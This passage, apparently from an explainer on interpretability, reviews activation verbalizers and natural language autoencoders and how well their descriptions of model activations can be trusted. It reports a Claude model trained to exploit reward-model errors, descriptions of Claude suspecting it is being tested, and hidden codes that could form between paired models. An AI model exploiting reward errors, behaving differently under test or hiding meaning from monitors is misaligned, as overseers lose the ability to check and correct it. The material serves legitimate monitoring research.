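Multiplying v by ‖h‖/‖v‖ gives it the same length as h. For example, if h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to a twentieth of its length. The verbalizer then answers in text, and training adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make the known answer more likely.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether verbalizers can find facts that are absent from the visible text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When asked a direct question about the activations, the verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions in base64. The verbalizer identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

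The secret-word test is the more convincing of the two, because the word is stored in the target's weights and doesn't appear in the prompt. The verbalizer was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it couldn't have learned the words that way. Even choosing at random from the list of 20 words would have been right only 5% of the time. However, the verbalizer was wrong in nearly four cases out of five.

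### What the verbalizer already knows

Many other tests require the verbalizer to learn only the input text from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalizers on six kinds of facts, such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with the same kind of model given the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA verbalizer and the text-only model both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%.

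A verbalizer can do well on such questions by working out that the text mentioned the United States, then answering "dollar" from its own knowledge. To test this, the researchers trained another model to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. Llama did at least as well as the verbalizer on four of the six kinds of questions.

They then fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, so that the targets learned facts the verbalizer hadn't. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbalizer got the person's country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and the facts were both made up, the verbalizer got every question wrong.

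In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target hadn't. The verbalizer's answers still matched the made-up facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches may have been guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but any knowledge behind them must have come from the verbalizer.

The verbalizer may not be the only cause of these failures. In a version with more invented people, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the facts may have been hard to find by any method. The verbalizer's training also matters. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained verbalizers can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning added to a target. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that verbalizers remain hard to evaluate,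 because a model that only reconstructs the surrounding text can often match one that reads the target's state.

### From activation to text and back

Question-answering verbalizers need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right description of most activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two models. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a *reconstructor* R tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average squared error:

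L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective, but it uses a list of strengths where this method uses a description. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer that produced h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors.

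A plain copy of the target produces nonsense when it receives one of its own later activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. This training gives the verbalizer a readable style, but it also teaches it Claude's guesses about a model's internal states.

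The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone got the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. After the full training, it was 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models they studied, each at a single layer.

These figures are impressive for a description of under 500 tokens, but variance is a poor guide to importance, so they don't mean that English can express 60–80% of what the model represents. In the J-space experiments, a small share of a concept's variance accounted for most of its effect on Claude's answers, so the missing 20–40% could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

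The descriptions also became more informative during training, according to five tests in which the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that could read the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so these results don't show that the descriptions reveal more than the input text does.

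### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it didn't. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for recurring themes.

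The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims shouldn't help the reconstructor. Deleting a single true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this if training rewards any claim that moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is true. For example, naming a Korean source that the text doesn't cite can still point the reconstructor towards Korean history.

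All these checks are about the input text. They don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about what the model is doing, which we can't look up in a transcript.

### Private codes

In an extreme case, the two models could develop a code unrelated to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the objective doesn't prevent this. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To keep the text readable, the researchers also penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial style.

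A code could still hide in readable text, such as in the choice of synonyms or the order of paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

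However, a code can also survive paraphrasing. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a text about kings" whenever the text is a legal contract, and the reconstructor has learned to turn this false description into the activation for contracts. A paraphrase about monarchs, or a French version about *rois*, would probably work just as well, because the description's meaning would carry the code.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the true content of each state was known. Pairs of models trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. Two natural changes to the training didn't fix the problem. One rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on, but mainly changed which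 sentences the measure counted. The paper proposes flipping each claim in a description to its opposite and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. Combined with a separate check of whether the claim is true, this could expose the code about kings, which a paraphrase test would miss.

These results show that good reconstruction and fluent English aren't enough to rule out such a code, but not that Claude's verbalizers use one. If they often did, the claims about Claude's input would look much stranger.

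### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description can fail to explain an activation even if it contains no code. Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the verbalizer describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if it moved the reconstruction away from the activation.

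*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early sign of this gap from a similar system that Chalnev built independently. The system's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that the model has an internal language. I could describe a photograph well enough for someone to paint a similar one, but this wouldn't make the photograph a text. Likewise, "this line is 42 characters long" may be enough for a reconstructor to find the right point on Claude's curve for character counts. The description would be correct and the reconstruction good, but the state is a position on a curve and has no words or grammar. The reconstructor has learned to convert English into the model's format,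 so the sentence's structure may exist only in the description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Their method describes what an activation contains at one point, but it can't currently show the geometry of a representation or the algorithm that uses it. A successful translation is therefore evidence that English can express the content of a state, but it doesn't show whether that content is stored as basis functions or as symbols, or which strategy uses it.

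### Changing the reader

If a description depends on the verbalizer's own knowledge, a different verbalizer should produce a different description. We could train a model that lacks the target's knowledge to read the same activations, and see which claims remain. Early results were poor. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got between 0% and 20% of the answers right on the six kinds of facts, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama reading its own activations.

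More recent methods seem to do better. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one shared model to read the activations of several targets. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, can read the activations of larger models better than verbalizers made from those models. A reader therefore doesn't have to be a copy of the target. But two readers can agree because both have learned the same common facts, such as that the United States uses the dollar, so their agreement is most informative on facts that only the target has learned.

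An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows why this control matters. They trained a natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in how a reward model scores answers. This target model had learned about the errors from a made-up academic study. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, even though the autoencoder's training data didn't include it. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had the same knowledge in its weights. The activations probably played some part, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A verbalizer made from an unmodified Haiku would be a cleaner test.

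### Changing what the description names

The most direct check is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description mentioned "rabbit", which suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation:

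Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

A strong enough edit stopped Claude from ending the line with "rabbit". About half the attempts succeeded, usually producing "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change Haiku 3.5's when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located its planning.

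The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions said even numbers earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description described something Claude uses to choose its answer. The researchers call it a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer, since the same edit would affect any of these.

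The same difficulty arises with descriptions of Claude suspecting that it is being tested. These were more common during tests than in real use, even when Claude didn't mention any suspicion, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but a state that responds only to artificial wording would produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare clumsy prompts from real users with polished prompts that are obviously tests, and see which ones produce the descriptions.

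Edits could also test for grammar. If a description says that cats are chasing dogs, researchers could swap the two nouns, add the resulting difference to the target's activation, and see whether the target answers questions as though the dogs were chasing the cats. The result would point to reusable symbols only if the same change also worked for other animals and verbs.
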